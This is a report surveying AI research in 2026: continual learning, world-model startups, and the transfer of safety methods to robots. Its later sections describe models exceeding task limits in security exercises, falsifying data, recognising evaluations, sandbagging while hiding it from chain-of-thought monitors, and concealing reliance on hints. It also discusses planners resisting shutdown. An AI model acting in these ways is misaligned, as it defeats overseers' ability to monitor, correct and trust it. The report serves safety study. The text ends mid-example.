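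Titans handled texts of more than 2 million tokens in tests that required finding and combining scattered facts. In late 2025 the same group at Google proposed nested learning, which treats a model as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. Some parts change with almost every token and hold recent details, while others change rarely and preserve general knowledge. The group's test model, Hope, had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. It averaged about 57% on language and reasoning tests, compared with 52% for a transformer of the same size trained on the same amount of text. But Titans scored almost as well as Hope, so most of the gain over the transformer came from the earlier design.

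These results are promising at roughly equal compute, but Hope is about one two-thousandth the size of Kimi K3, and Google has not announced that Gemini uses either method. The tests also measure memory within a text more than lasting learning. A model that learned a new job over several months would have to keep its old skills, which neural networks often lose when they train on new material.

Lasting changes would also take a lot of storage. If each user had a personal version of just 1% of K3's parameters, at one byte each, a million users would need 28 petabytes. Sharing the changes among users would avoid this, but it could expose one person's private information to another or let a malicious user teach the model something harmful. The developer would also have to keep testing the model after release, because people would no longer be using the version it approved.

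## Are language models enough, and who is betting that they are not?

Language models are already enough for much programming, mathematics and office work. It is less clear whether they can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Four prominent researchers have founded companies based on the view that AGI will require more than larger language models. The researchers point to real weaknesses in these models, but progress in 2026 has undermined the strongest versions of their arguments.

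### The four founders

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. He thinks language models are useful but won't lead to human-level intelligence, because an intelligent agent has to predict the consequences of its actions. According to Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), AMI is building world models that predict in latent space, as Meta's V-JEPA 2 does, though the lab accepts that generative prediction has worked very well for language.

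AMI Labs' *Official launch* (2026) announced a first funding round of $1.03 billion in March. Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). AMI's target uses include factory control, robotics and healthcare, and VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* describes a partnership with the healthcare company Nabla. In September an AMI executive said the company was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

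Fei-Fei Li created ImageNet, the image database that helped make deep learning practical, and co-founded World Labs in 2024. She says the company began from the belief that "language alone isn't sufficient". It had raised about $230 million before 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *World Labs closes $1B investment backed by Nvidia, AMD and Autodesk* (2026), and raised another $1 billion in February. World Labs has released more than the other three companies have, and its releases include Marble, Atlas and tools for developers. In September the chip maker AMD agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion in shares. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that AMD expects to complete the deal by the end of the year and that Li will become its chief scientist.

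David Silver led the development of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to reach superintelligence with the methods that worked in games. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by reinforcement learning. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned only by playing against itself and became stronger than AlphaGo. Silver is betting that learning without human examples can also produce stronger systems outside games. In early 2026 the company was reportedly raising about $1 billion, and *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) puts its valuation at $5 billion. Its reported progress so far consists of hiring staff and securing computing power. It named six senior recruits as "cofounders" in September, and it will train its "superlearners" on Google's cloud, according to *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal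 for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026).

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been an "age of scaling", in which labs made progress by applying the same method at a larger scale, and that AI now needed new research ideas. His main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people. He declined to describe his alternative in detail. SSI had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, and had released no product by the end of that year.

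### How large are these bets?

OpenAI's reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in a single quarter of 2026 comes to about $118 million a day.

| | Amount | Equivalent days of OpenAI's losses |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs, first round | $1.03 billion | 9 |
| World Labs, all rounds | $1.23 billion | 10 |
| SSI, up to April 2025 | $3 billion | 25 |
| AMD's price for World Labs | $8.2 billion | 69 |

A company's loss doesn't measure its research spending, and Sutskever argues that the gap in research between SSI and the big labs is smaller than it looks because the big labs spend so much on serving customers. OpenAI's accounts only partly support him. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, more than SSI had raised by the following spring.

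World models may also need more computing than language models, at least when they generate video. Goldman (2026), in *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'*, reports that one such model, from the start-up Odyssey, uses a whole Nvidia H200 chip for each user, and that the chip costs up to $40,000. At that price, AMI's entire first funding round would buy about 26,000 chips, or roughly 1.5% of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in December 2025. AMI's approach should need less computing because it does not generate pixels.

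A billion dollars is still enough to test an idea. Microsoft invested that much in OpenAI in 2019, the year before GPT-3. AMI has no product after nine months, but that is too soon to conclude much. The investments also don't show that language models are failing. Nvidia has invested in both AMI and World Labs, but it also sells chips to the language model companies, so it profits whichever approach wins.

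### Do errors accumulate?

LeCun popularised the argument that language models build up errors as they write, much as world models do over many steps. If each token independently has a probability e of ruining the answer, an answer of n tokens is right with probability:

(1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a 1% chance of error (e = 0.01), the chance of an answer with no errors is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) restates the argument and proposes world models as a remedy. A world model keeps an explicit record of the current state, so it can compare its predictions with what happens and correct itself.

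The arithmetic is right, but the premises do not describe current models well. Errors in tokens are not independent, and few tokens are critical, since many different sentences can express the same correct step. Models also go back and fix mistakes. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, after going wrong, a 10% chance of recovering at each step. As the answer gets longer, the chance that the model is correct at a given step levels off at about 91% (0.1 ÷ 0.11) instead of falling toward zero.

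Google DeepMind reports that Gemma 4's answers averaged 7,207 tokens and that the model scored 88.3% on competition mathematics. For answers of that length, the formula with e = 0.01 gives a success rate of practically zero.

Alaswad and colleagues support their case with a game called FLUX, whose rules they wrote in ordinary language. They turned the rules into a simulator and trained agents in it by reinforcement learning. These agents won about 79% of the time, compared with 11% for language models that played from the text. But unlike the language models, the agents had practised the game and could see its exact state. The result is good evidence that tracking the state helps, but much weaker evidence that a language model can't learn to do so. Alaswad and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

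Long tasks provide a better test. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, up from about an hour in March 2025. Horizons have recently doubled about every 3.6 months.

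The accumulation formula can be rewritten for these figures. If a model with horizon h fails at a constant rate, its chance of completing a task of length t is:

2^(−t/h)

A model with a one-hour horizon would have had about one chance in 134 million of completing a 27-hour task. The best public models now complete such tasks half the time. METR's newer tasks are different and harder, so the comparison is rough, but the failure rate has clearly fallen a lot, and this did not require replacing next-token prediction.

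The argument still applies to very long projects. By the same formula, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 160-hour project, about a month's work, less than 2% of the time. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 160 hours in about nine months. But METR's tasks are largely software, where an agent can run its code and see what went wrong. Errors could accumulate much faster in work without that feedback.

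### Does text leave out the physical world?

At a conference in July, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In his lectures, he calculates that a four-year-old has received about 115 terabytes of visual data, based on about 16,000 waking hours and optic nerves that carry roughly 2 megabytes a second. A large language model is trained on about the same amount of data as text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

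The calculation counts raw data, most of which is repetitive. LeCun's own design depends on that repetition, because AMI's models ignore detail that isn't worth predicting. A sentence such as "glass breaks when it falls on stone" summarises many observations in fewer than 50 bytes. Children who are blind from birth also develop normal intelligence without any of those 115 terabytes. But they touch and move things, which suggests that acting on the world may matter more than watching it. Leading language models also now train on images as well as text.

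Learning to predict a sequence can produce a model of the world behind it, but does not guarantee one. The small model OthelloGPT learned to work out the positions on a game board from lists of moves alone. In a 2024 study, researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. It gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, so it had apparently not learned a coherent map (蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*).

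According to *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026), LeCun and Randall Balestriero have since reported that a small model trained on suitable data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. This would seriously challenge the idea that size is what matters. But a better picture is useful only if a system can act on it, and AMI has yet to show a system that does as many things as a language model.

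The robot results of autumn 2026 make it hard to defend LeCun's claim, from a lecture that Goldman quoted in May, that language systems were "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was succeeding in about two of every five attempts on a real two-armed robot. That is still far less reliable than a person, so it remains plausible that language models have a poor grasp of physical contact.

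### Do models have to learn from experience?

In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that labs have nearly exhausted the best human data in mathematics, programming and science. A model that imitates people, they wrote, also inherits their mistakes and cannot discover what nobody knows. An agent that learns from its own actions can keep producing new data, which improve as the agent does.

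Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn this way over months or years, with rewards that come from the world. A fitness assistant, for instance, could learn from changes in its user's heart rate and sleep rather than a person's opinion of its advice.

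Two mathematical results that were not in the training data have since disproved the idea that language models cannot go beyond what people know. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), in September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. That is roughly a century of continuous work by a single agent. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that in December Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem.

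Silver and Sutton can reasonably take some credit for this. Labs have come to rely on reinforcement learning, and mathematics suits it well because software can check the answers. The results are harder to reconcile with a company's plan to do without language models, since AlphaProof started from one. Go systems turned out not to need human games to learn from, but Go has a perfect simulator and a clear winner, and a hospital has neither. If each treatment takes a year to show its effect, no agent can learn from 100 million attempts, and textbook knowledge becomes a valuable head start.

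Sutton also complains that a language model stops learning once its developer releases it. He has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is his opinion rather than a measurement, and calls the tendency of neural networks to forget old skills "totally curable".

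ARC-AGI-3 offers some evidence on how much this limitation matters. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two set-ups. In the standard one, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories.

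| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's weights were the same throughout, so the difference comes from what it could carry from one turn to the next. With good short-term memory, Astra could learn a new game almost perfectly. Without it, Astra often failed to write down what it would need later, and more reasoning only partly made up for that. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with notes alone. The higher score is the relevant one for a customer who wants a job done, and the runs that achieved it also cost less.

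Astra's notes also contained much of what Alaswad and colleagues found missing in language models. Astra recorded the position of each object, the rules and its planned moves in a compact notation of its own. In a third set-up, where it could run code, it in effect built its own world model by writing small simulators of the games and checking their predictions against what happened.

ARC Prize does not call Astra an AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals. The games are also short, while learning a job takes months, and over that time the notes and stored reasoning would grow very large. Labs partly compensate by releasing new models often, but a general update does not teach a model how a particular hospital works.

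### Do models need too much data?

BabyLM, a research contest on training with little data, assumes that a child has heard or read up to 100 million words by about age 13. Olmo 3's pretraining used 5.5 trillion tokens, or very roughly 4 trillion words, which is about 40,000 times as many.

Sutskever thinks this inefficiency is a sign of something missing. He compares a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours with one who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because that student's talent is more general. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, which would explain why a model can excel at a programming test but introduce a new bug when asked to fix one in real software.

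One reply is that people don't start from nothing either, since evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. It is hard to know how much weight this deserves. Evolution could explain why people see and move so well, but it had little time to prepare them for programming or algebra, which they also learn from relatively few examples.

A more practical reply is that a lab pretrains a model once and then uses it for millions of tasks, so users care about how quickly the finished model learns something new. On ARC-AGI-3, when its reasoning was preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize, which had tested about 500 members of the public, expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, but it no longer does in short games with exact rules.

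Data efficiency still matters wherever data are scarce, as in robotics and laboratory biology. A method that learned from a hundredth of the data would be worth far more in these fields than in writing. It would also help with skilled work, much of which consists of unusual tasks with few examples to learn from.

### Where language models still fall short

Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Staff graded the answers by hand against that standard, giving Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also had trouble identifying the important findings and preferred their own work to better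 work by people.

This is one organisation's work, judged by its own staff, and two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. But the 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal benchmark results suggests that benchmarks miss something important about research. The weaknesses also fit Sutskever's complaint about generalisation better than LeCun's about physics, because a model that could predict how a cup falls might still not know which result belongs at the top of a report.

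*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that can be verified and on open-ended work. The gap probably comes from how labs train models. Software can easily reward a correct proof or a working program, but nobody has a comparable check for whether a research question was worth asking. METR finds that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may reflect slower progress rather than a limit.

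The chasm is also a problem for Silver's bet. Learning from experience requires a signal of success, and open-ended work often provides one late or not at all. His approach would have to solve the same problem that currently holds back reinforcement learning in language models.

### Language models with additions

Demis Hassabis takes a position between the founders and those who expect scaling to be enough. At an Axios event in December 2025, he said labs should scale current systems as far as possible, because the result would at least be a key component of AGI and might be all of it. But he expected AGI to require one or two more breakthroughs, and has named world models and continual learning among the missing pieces. His company is hedging accordingly. *What comes after AGI?*, by Google DeepMind's Genewein (2026), lists both larger models and "technological paradigm shifts" among four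 possible routes from AGI to superintelligence.

Supporters of world models are often just as cautious about their own approach. LeCun regards a world model as one component of an intelligent system. Danijar Hafner, who leads the Dreamer project, told the original source of 蒋's article that a system that could represent how the world works would be very close to AGI, but that current ones still struggle to reason over long periods. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum doubts that larger world models will reproduce human thought, which includes reasoning about other people's minds. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says AI lacks a reliable sense of what it does and doesn't know. She worries that people use "world model" as a label for everything current AI is missing.

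If the missing pieces can be added to a language model, the frontier labs are well placed to add them. They can give the model better memory, train it on robot data or connect it to a separate world model, as Google has already done with Gemini and Genie 4. LeCun could then be right about what language models lack, and a language model company could still build it first. His company has a better chance if prediction in latent space has to replace next-token training from the start, because the labs would have much less to build on.

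## Do safety methods made for language models work on other systems?

Some safety methods made for language models also work on other systems. Developers can test the behaviour of almost any system, and researchers have begun to decode the internal activity of robot and protein models. Written rules and readable reasoning transfer less well, because they help only when a system uses words to decide what to do. Most existing methods still work when a general-purpose language model controls a robot. OpenAI's move towards controlling robots with its main models therefore has a safety advantage, although those models are becoming harder to monitor.

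Each method needs something different from the system:

- Written rules need a system that understands text and can connect it to its own actions.
- Reading the chain of thought needs reasoning in words that actually influences what the system does.
- Interpretability, which means finding out what internal activity represents, needs access to that activity and known facts to compare it with.
- Behavioural evaluation needs many realistic trials and a way to recognise failure.

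| System | Written rules | Chain of thought | Interpretability | Behavioural evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model driving a robot | Work, if it judges the scene correctly | Readable, except while a control program runs | Works as for other language models | Works, but the model may recognise a test |
| VLA | Work mainly in its language model | Readable only in some designs | Early results | Works, but real trials are slow |
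| Planner with a world model | Must become a score for predicted outcomes | None, though people can view some plans | Parts are easy to locate but may be hard to read | Can miss rare errors that planning finds |
| Latent reasoner | Work | Partly or wholly missing | Promising in small models | Works |
| Scientific model | Do not apply | None | Good results | Works for accuracy |

### Rules for robots

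In 2009 roboticists gave this reason for not building Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics into their machines: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models have removed that obstacle. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, then trains on the revised answers.

Google DeepMind applied written rules to robots in AutoRT, a January 2024 system that used a language model to propose tasks for up to 20 robots at once. The rules prohibited the model from proposing tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The robots also stopped automatically if the force on their joints passed a limit, and a supervisor with an off switch kept them in sight.

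*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind later automated rule-writing. A language model drafts rules from examples of dangerous situations, then looks for cases where a rule gives the wrong answer and amends it. For instance, a rule against handing people sharp objects would stop a robot from helping a cook. These amendments tend to make the rules more general.

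The same work introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests how well models judge whether an action is safe or desirable. Its questions are based on photographs of real scenes and on hospital injury reports. A model given the best set of generated rules agreed with human judgements 84.3% of the time, more often than when it was given rules written by people or no rules. ASIMOV is not a sample of ordinary household situations, so a robot's error rate at home could be much lower or higher.

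Google DeepMind also trained its Gemini Robotics-ER models, which reason about physical scenes, on questions like these. In *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the models scored about as well as the general-purpose Gemini 2.0 Flash, so training for robotics had apparently not weakened their understanding of physical danger. The second version of the benchmark, used in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), also includes questions about how severe an injury could be and what an action would lead to.

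ASIMOV mostly tests a model's knowledge, and a robot whose model has learned the rules can still cause harm. In Anthropic's July trials, a rule against hitting things would not have stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from steering a robot dog into a bin, because the model misjudged the bin as out of the way. In a VLA, the language model may also interpret an instruction correctly while the action module moves the arm badly. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* therefore describes several layers of protection, with separate systems for physical hazards such as collisions.

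A model's safety training in conversation may also fail when the model controls a robot. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania got language models controlling three kinds of robot to accept harmful commands in every test case. In a simulated household test from the same year, the most cautious agent refused only 10% of the clearly described hazardous tasks. Those models are now several generations old, but a likely cause of the failures remains. A model trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation may not refuse to carry out a series of movements that each look harmless.

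Newer evidence comes from software agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in which AISI gave the model difficult simulated security exercises. In a subset of runs chosen because they were likely to tempt the model, Astra always considered the limits of its task in its reasoning but often went beyond them anyway. It attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Specific rules clearly help, but nobody can list every hazard in a home in advance.

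### Reading the chain of thought

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually a language model that reads another model's reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this reasoning may reveal intentions the model has learned to keep out of its answers, because reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer and not the reasoning directly.

Monitoring a language model's reasoning works when the model chooses a robot's movements one at a time. In one robot test, GPT-6 Astra took about 18 seconds per decision, which gives a monitor time to read the reasoning before the robot moves. If the model instead writes a control program, its reasoning ends before the program runs, so the monitor has to check the code and predict what it will do in situations the reasoning may not have covered.

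Most VLAs produce no written reasoning, but some newer ones do, including Gemini Robotics 1.5. MolmoAct draws its planned path on the camera image before it moves. A person can compare that path with what the arm does, but the path does not explain why the system chose it. A planner with a video world model can show its predictions as video, while one that predicts in latent space produces only lists of numbers. AlphaFold and other scientific models produce no readable reasoning, though a language model that operates them does.

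Reading the reasoning is also becoming less reliable for ordinary language models. In March 2026, OpenAI's post *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated this lack of control as reassuring, since a model that cannot shape its reasoning will find it hard to mislead a monitor. Six months later, OpenAI reported that Astra was substantially less monitorable than earlier models. When researchers asked models to follow an arbitrary rule in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied 60.9% of the time in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

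Astra can also do more than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing any reasoning. AISI gave models mathematics problems that they had to answer immediately, and measured how long a person would take to solve the problems that each model got right half the time. This was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that a similar measure doubled about once a year from 2019. At that rate, the increase amounts to about three years of progress. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result.

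A model that needs less written reasoning reveals less to a monitor. In one experiment, OpenAI told both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and to conceal it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that also saw the model's actions were much better at catching sabotage, which leaves more visible traces than a wrong answer. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so tasks that need a lot of written reasoning should still be easier to monitor.

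Most of these results come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The trend is still worrying. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

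### Does latent reasoning make this worse?

Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that OpenAI used looping (repeated passes through the same layers) in part of Astra. OpenAI's researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. The company has not published the full design, but Astra appears to be the first main model from a frontier lab known to use looping.

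OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*. Depth here means the number of sequential steps needed to produce a token. The same analysis argues that looping 32 layers twice should be no harder to monitor than running 64 ordinary layers once.

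Doubling the depth may still matter, however. The analysis cites research suggesting that a model with 1.3 times as many layers could do tasks twice as long without written reasoning. At that rate, doubling the depth would make those tasks about six times as long. Repeating the same layers probably adds less, and the estimate is uncertain. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that the new architecture is not the particular cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning.

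Many of the critics Kahn spoke to were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. A developer might be able to increase the number of loops later with little extra training, and competitors might go further than OpenAI. Large looped models have so far used few loops, possibly because adding more is an inefficient use of computing power, so it is unclear whether developers would race to add more.

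The best direct evidence comes from ByteDance's small Ouro models, in which researchers can change the number of loops. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, added the correct answer to each question as if it were the user's guess. They then checked whether the model's reasoning admitted to relying on it. Their score compares how often a monitor noticed this with how often the guess must have mattered:

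score = share of correct answers that the monitor flags ÷ share of correct answers due to the guess

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly with the guess and 45% without it. At least half of its correct answers are then due to the guess. If the monitor flags only 30% of them, the score is 60%. (The researchers cap the score at 100%.)

The smaller Ouro model normally uses four loops. When the researchers told it to hide its reliance on the guess and increased the loops to eight, its score fell on three kinds of task:

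| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |

The other five kinds of task showed no consistent fall. Looped models were also not generally harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Extra loops can therefore make monitoring harder, but they do not always. The model had only 1.4 billion parameters and the logic test only 50 questions, so these figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a frontier model.

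Some latent reasoning models write out no reasoning at all. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) studied models with about a billion parameters that had learned to replace written steps with internal states. The researchers trained the models to exploit hints and then tried to detect when a hint had changed an answer. The most consistent detector was a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity as it produced the answer. It worked on both written and latent reasoning. A monitor that read written reasoning did as well as the probe in mathematics, where the written steps often didn't match the answer, but not in general question answering.

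This is encouraging because the behaviour could still be detected without the text. But the researchers knew exactly which behaviour to look for and had labelled examples to train the probe, whereas a chain-of-thought monitor can detect misbehaviour that nobody anticipated. The probe also needs access to the model's internals, which outside users of a commercial model do not have.

Limiting the loops for each token may not limit hidden reasoning over a whole answer. In some designs, early loops on a new token can read the results of late loops on previous tokens. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* points out that such a model could continue a long line of reasoning internally while writing meaningless filler. It is not publicly known whether Astra works this way.

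### Finding what internal activity represents

One of the main interpretability tools is the sparse autoencoder. A layer of a neural network represents far more things than it has numbers, so each number mixes several of them together. The autoencoder learns a larger set of directions, called features, and rebuilds the layer's activity x from as few of them as it can:

x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_m v_m

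loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

Each v is a direction and each f is its strength, which is zero or positive. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps most strengths at zero. If training succeeds, many features each correspond to one recognisable thing.

The method does not require text, so it can also work on a VLA. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies it to the activity for each patch of the camera image, each word of the instruction and each part of the coming action. To test whether the policy uses a feature, researchers can steer the policy by fixing that feature at a high value while the robot works. If a feature that seems to represent closing the gripper also controls it, the gripper should close.

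Steering already works for simple properties of movement. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found directions inside two open models, π0 and OpenVLA, that are linked to how fast and which way the robot moves. Adjusting them changed the robot's movements without retraining, both in simulation and on a real arm. Researchers have since linked features to events during a task (*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, 2026) and sought finer control (*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, 2026). Finding out whether a policy will behave dangerously in an unfamiliar setting is much harder than slowing down an arm, though the latter is useful.

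Biological models have given some of the clearest results, because biologists have already labelled many proteins and genes. InterPLM, a study of the protein model ESM-2 by Elana Simon and James Zou, found up to 2,548 features in a layer that matched known concepts, such as the places where other molecules bind. These features covered up to 143 concepts, compared with 15 for individual neurons. The Arc Institute and the interpretability company Goodfire did similar work on Evo 2, a model trained to predict the next letter of DNA. They found features for the boundaries between parts of genes and for viral DNA inside bacterial genomes.

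These features could help scientists check a prediction or discover something the model has learned that they don't know. The safety benefit differs from that in a language model because AlphaFold has no goals to conceal. The useful question is what the model has learned and whether someone could misuse it.

### Testing behaviour

Behavioural evaluation transfers most easily because it requires only a system's inputs and outputs. Its main weakness in language models is that a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. In the OpenAI system card, the evaluator Apollo Research reports that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41% to 51% of its samples at the two highest reasoning settings. Apollo therefore regards the low rates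 of misbehaviour as weak evidence that Astra is safe.

A language model that drives a robot could also behave better under test, particularly in a simulation that looks artificial. A VLA trained only to copy movements has no obvious reason to do so. For VLAs, the greater difficulty is running enough trials. If a robot causes no accidents in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its accident rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials. At 480 trials a day, the Ember-0 test stations would need two months, and a major update to the model could mean starting again. Simulation is faster, but the accident rates it gives may be wrong.

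Scientific models are much easier to test for accuracy. AlphaGenome takes about a second to score a mutation, and researchers can compare its scores with laboratory measurements. An accurate model can still be dangerous if misused, so accuracy tests cover only part of the risk.

### Are planners safer by design?

Yann LeCun thinks that AI systems should plan with a world model partly because this would make them easier to control. A 2024 lecture, which Currin (2024) describes in *Meta’s Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, promised systems that could plan and yet be "steerable and safe". LeCun proposes that engineers give the planner fixed guardrail objectives as well as a task:

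minimise C(ŝ) subject to G_i(ŝ) ≤ c_i for every guardrail i

Here ŝ is the future that the world model predicts, C measures how far it is from completing the task, and each G measures a kind of harm that must stay below a limit c. The system may carry out only plans that meet every limit. Rewording a request cannot bypass these guardrails in LeCun's planner, because they are part of the procedure that selects the action. A language model has instead learned a tendency to refuse, which a cleverly worded request can sometimes overcome.

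The safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that this could work in principle but argues that nobody knows how to write the objectives. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) examines LeCun's 2022 plan for such a system, which includes a fixed module that scores how good or bad a situation is. The plan mentions drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity, along with pleasure at human joy, but does not explain how to program them.

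Some of these drives could work against human control. A robot with a drive to keep its battery charged might try to stop people from unplugging it. Removing this drive would not solve the problem, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system stays switched on and has more resources.

The social drives are even harder to write. Engineers could ask people to label videos by whether the people in them seem happy, train a network to predict the labels, and then freeze it to protect it from tampering. But freezing the network would also preserve its mistakes. It might give a high score to people whom the AI had drugged into constant gratitude, or to a film with strange visual textures that happened to fool it, and the AI would then have a reason to make such films.

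LeCun has argued in online exchanges with critics that a system will follow its objectives if they are fixed and it optimises them while running. That leaves the problem of choosing good objectives, which LeCun considers easier than the critics do. He expects engineers to improve the objectives through testing, as they did with the safety of jet engines. He also argues that intelligence does not by itself create a desire to dominate, but this does not answer Byrnes, whose argument requires only that the system have a goal people might obstruct.

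One reader objected that LeCun's scoring module would receive the world model's latent representations, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make the scores more reliable but would make the labels harder to produce, since people cannot easily read the representations. The world model also keeps learning, so the meaning of its representations could change while the scoring module stays fixed. Byrnes notes that the architecture has one advantage for interpretability, because researchers would know which part holds the world model and which evaluates outcomes, even if both were hard to read.

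Even a perfectly written guardrail depends on the world model's predictions. Suppose a robot has to carry a pan of hot oil across a kitchen, and the guardrail rejects any plan with more than a 1% predicted chance of touching a person. The planner considers 1,000 routes:

- 100 routes go around the cook. They take 30 seconds and are safe.
- 900 routes pass close to the cook. They take 10 seconds and have a 20% chance of contact.

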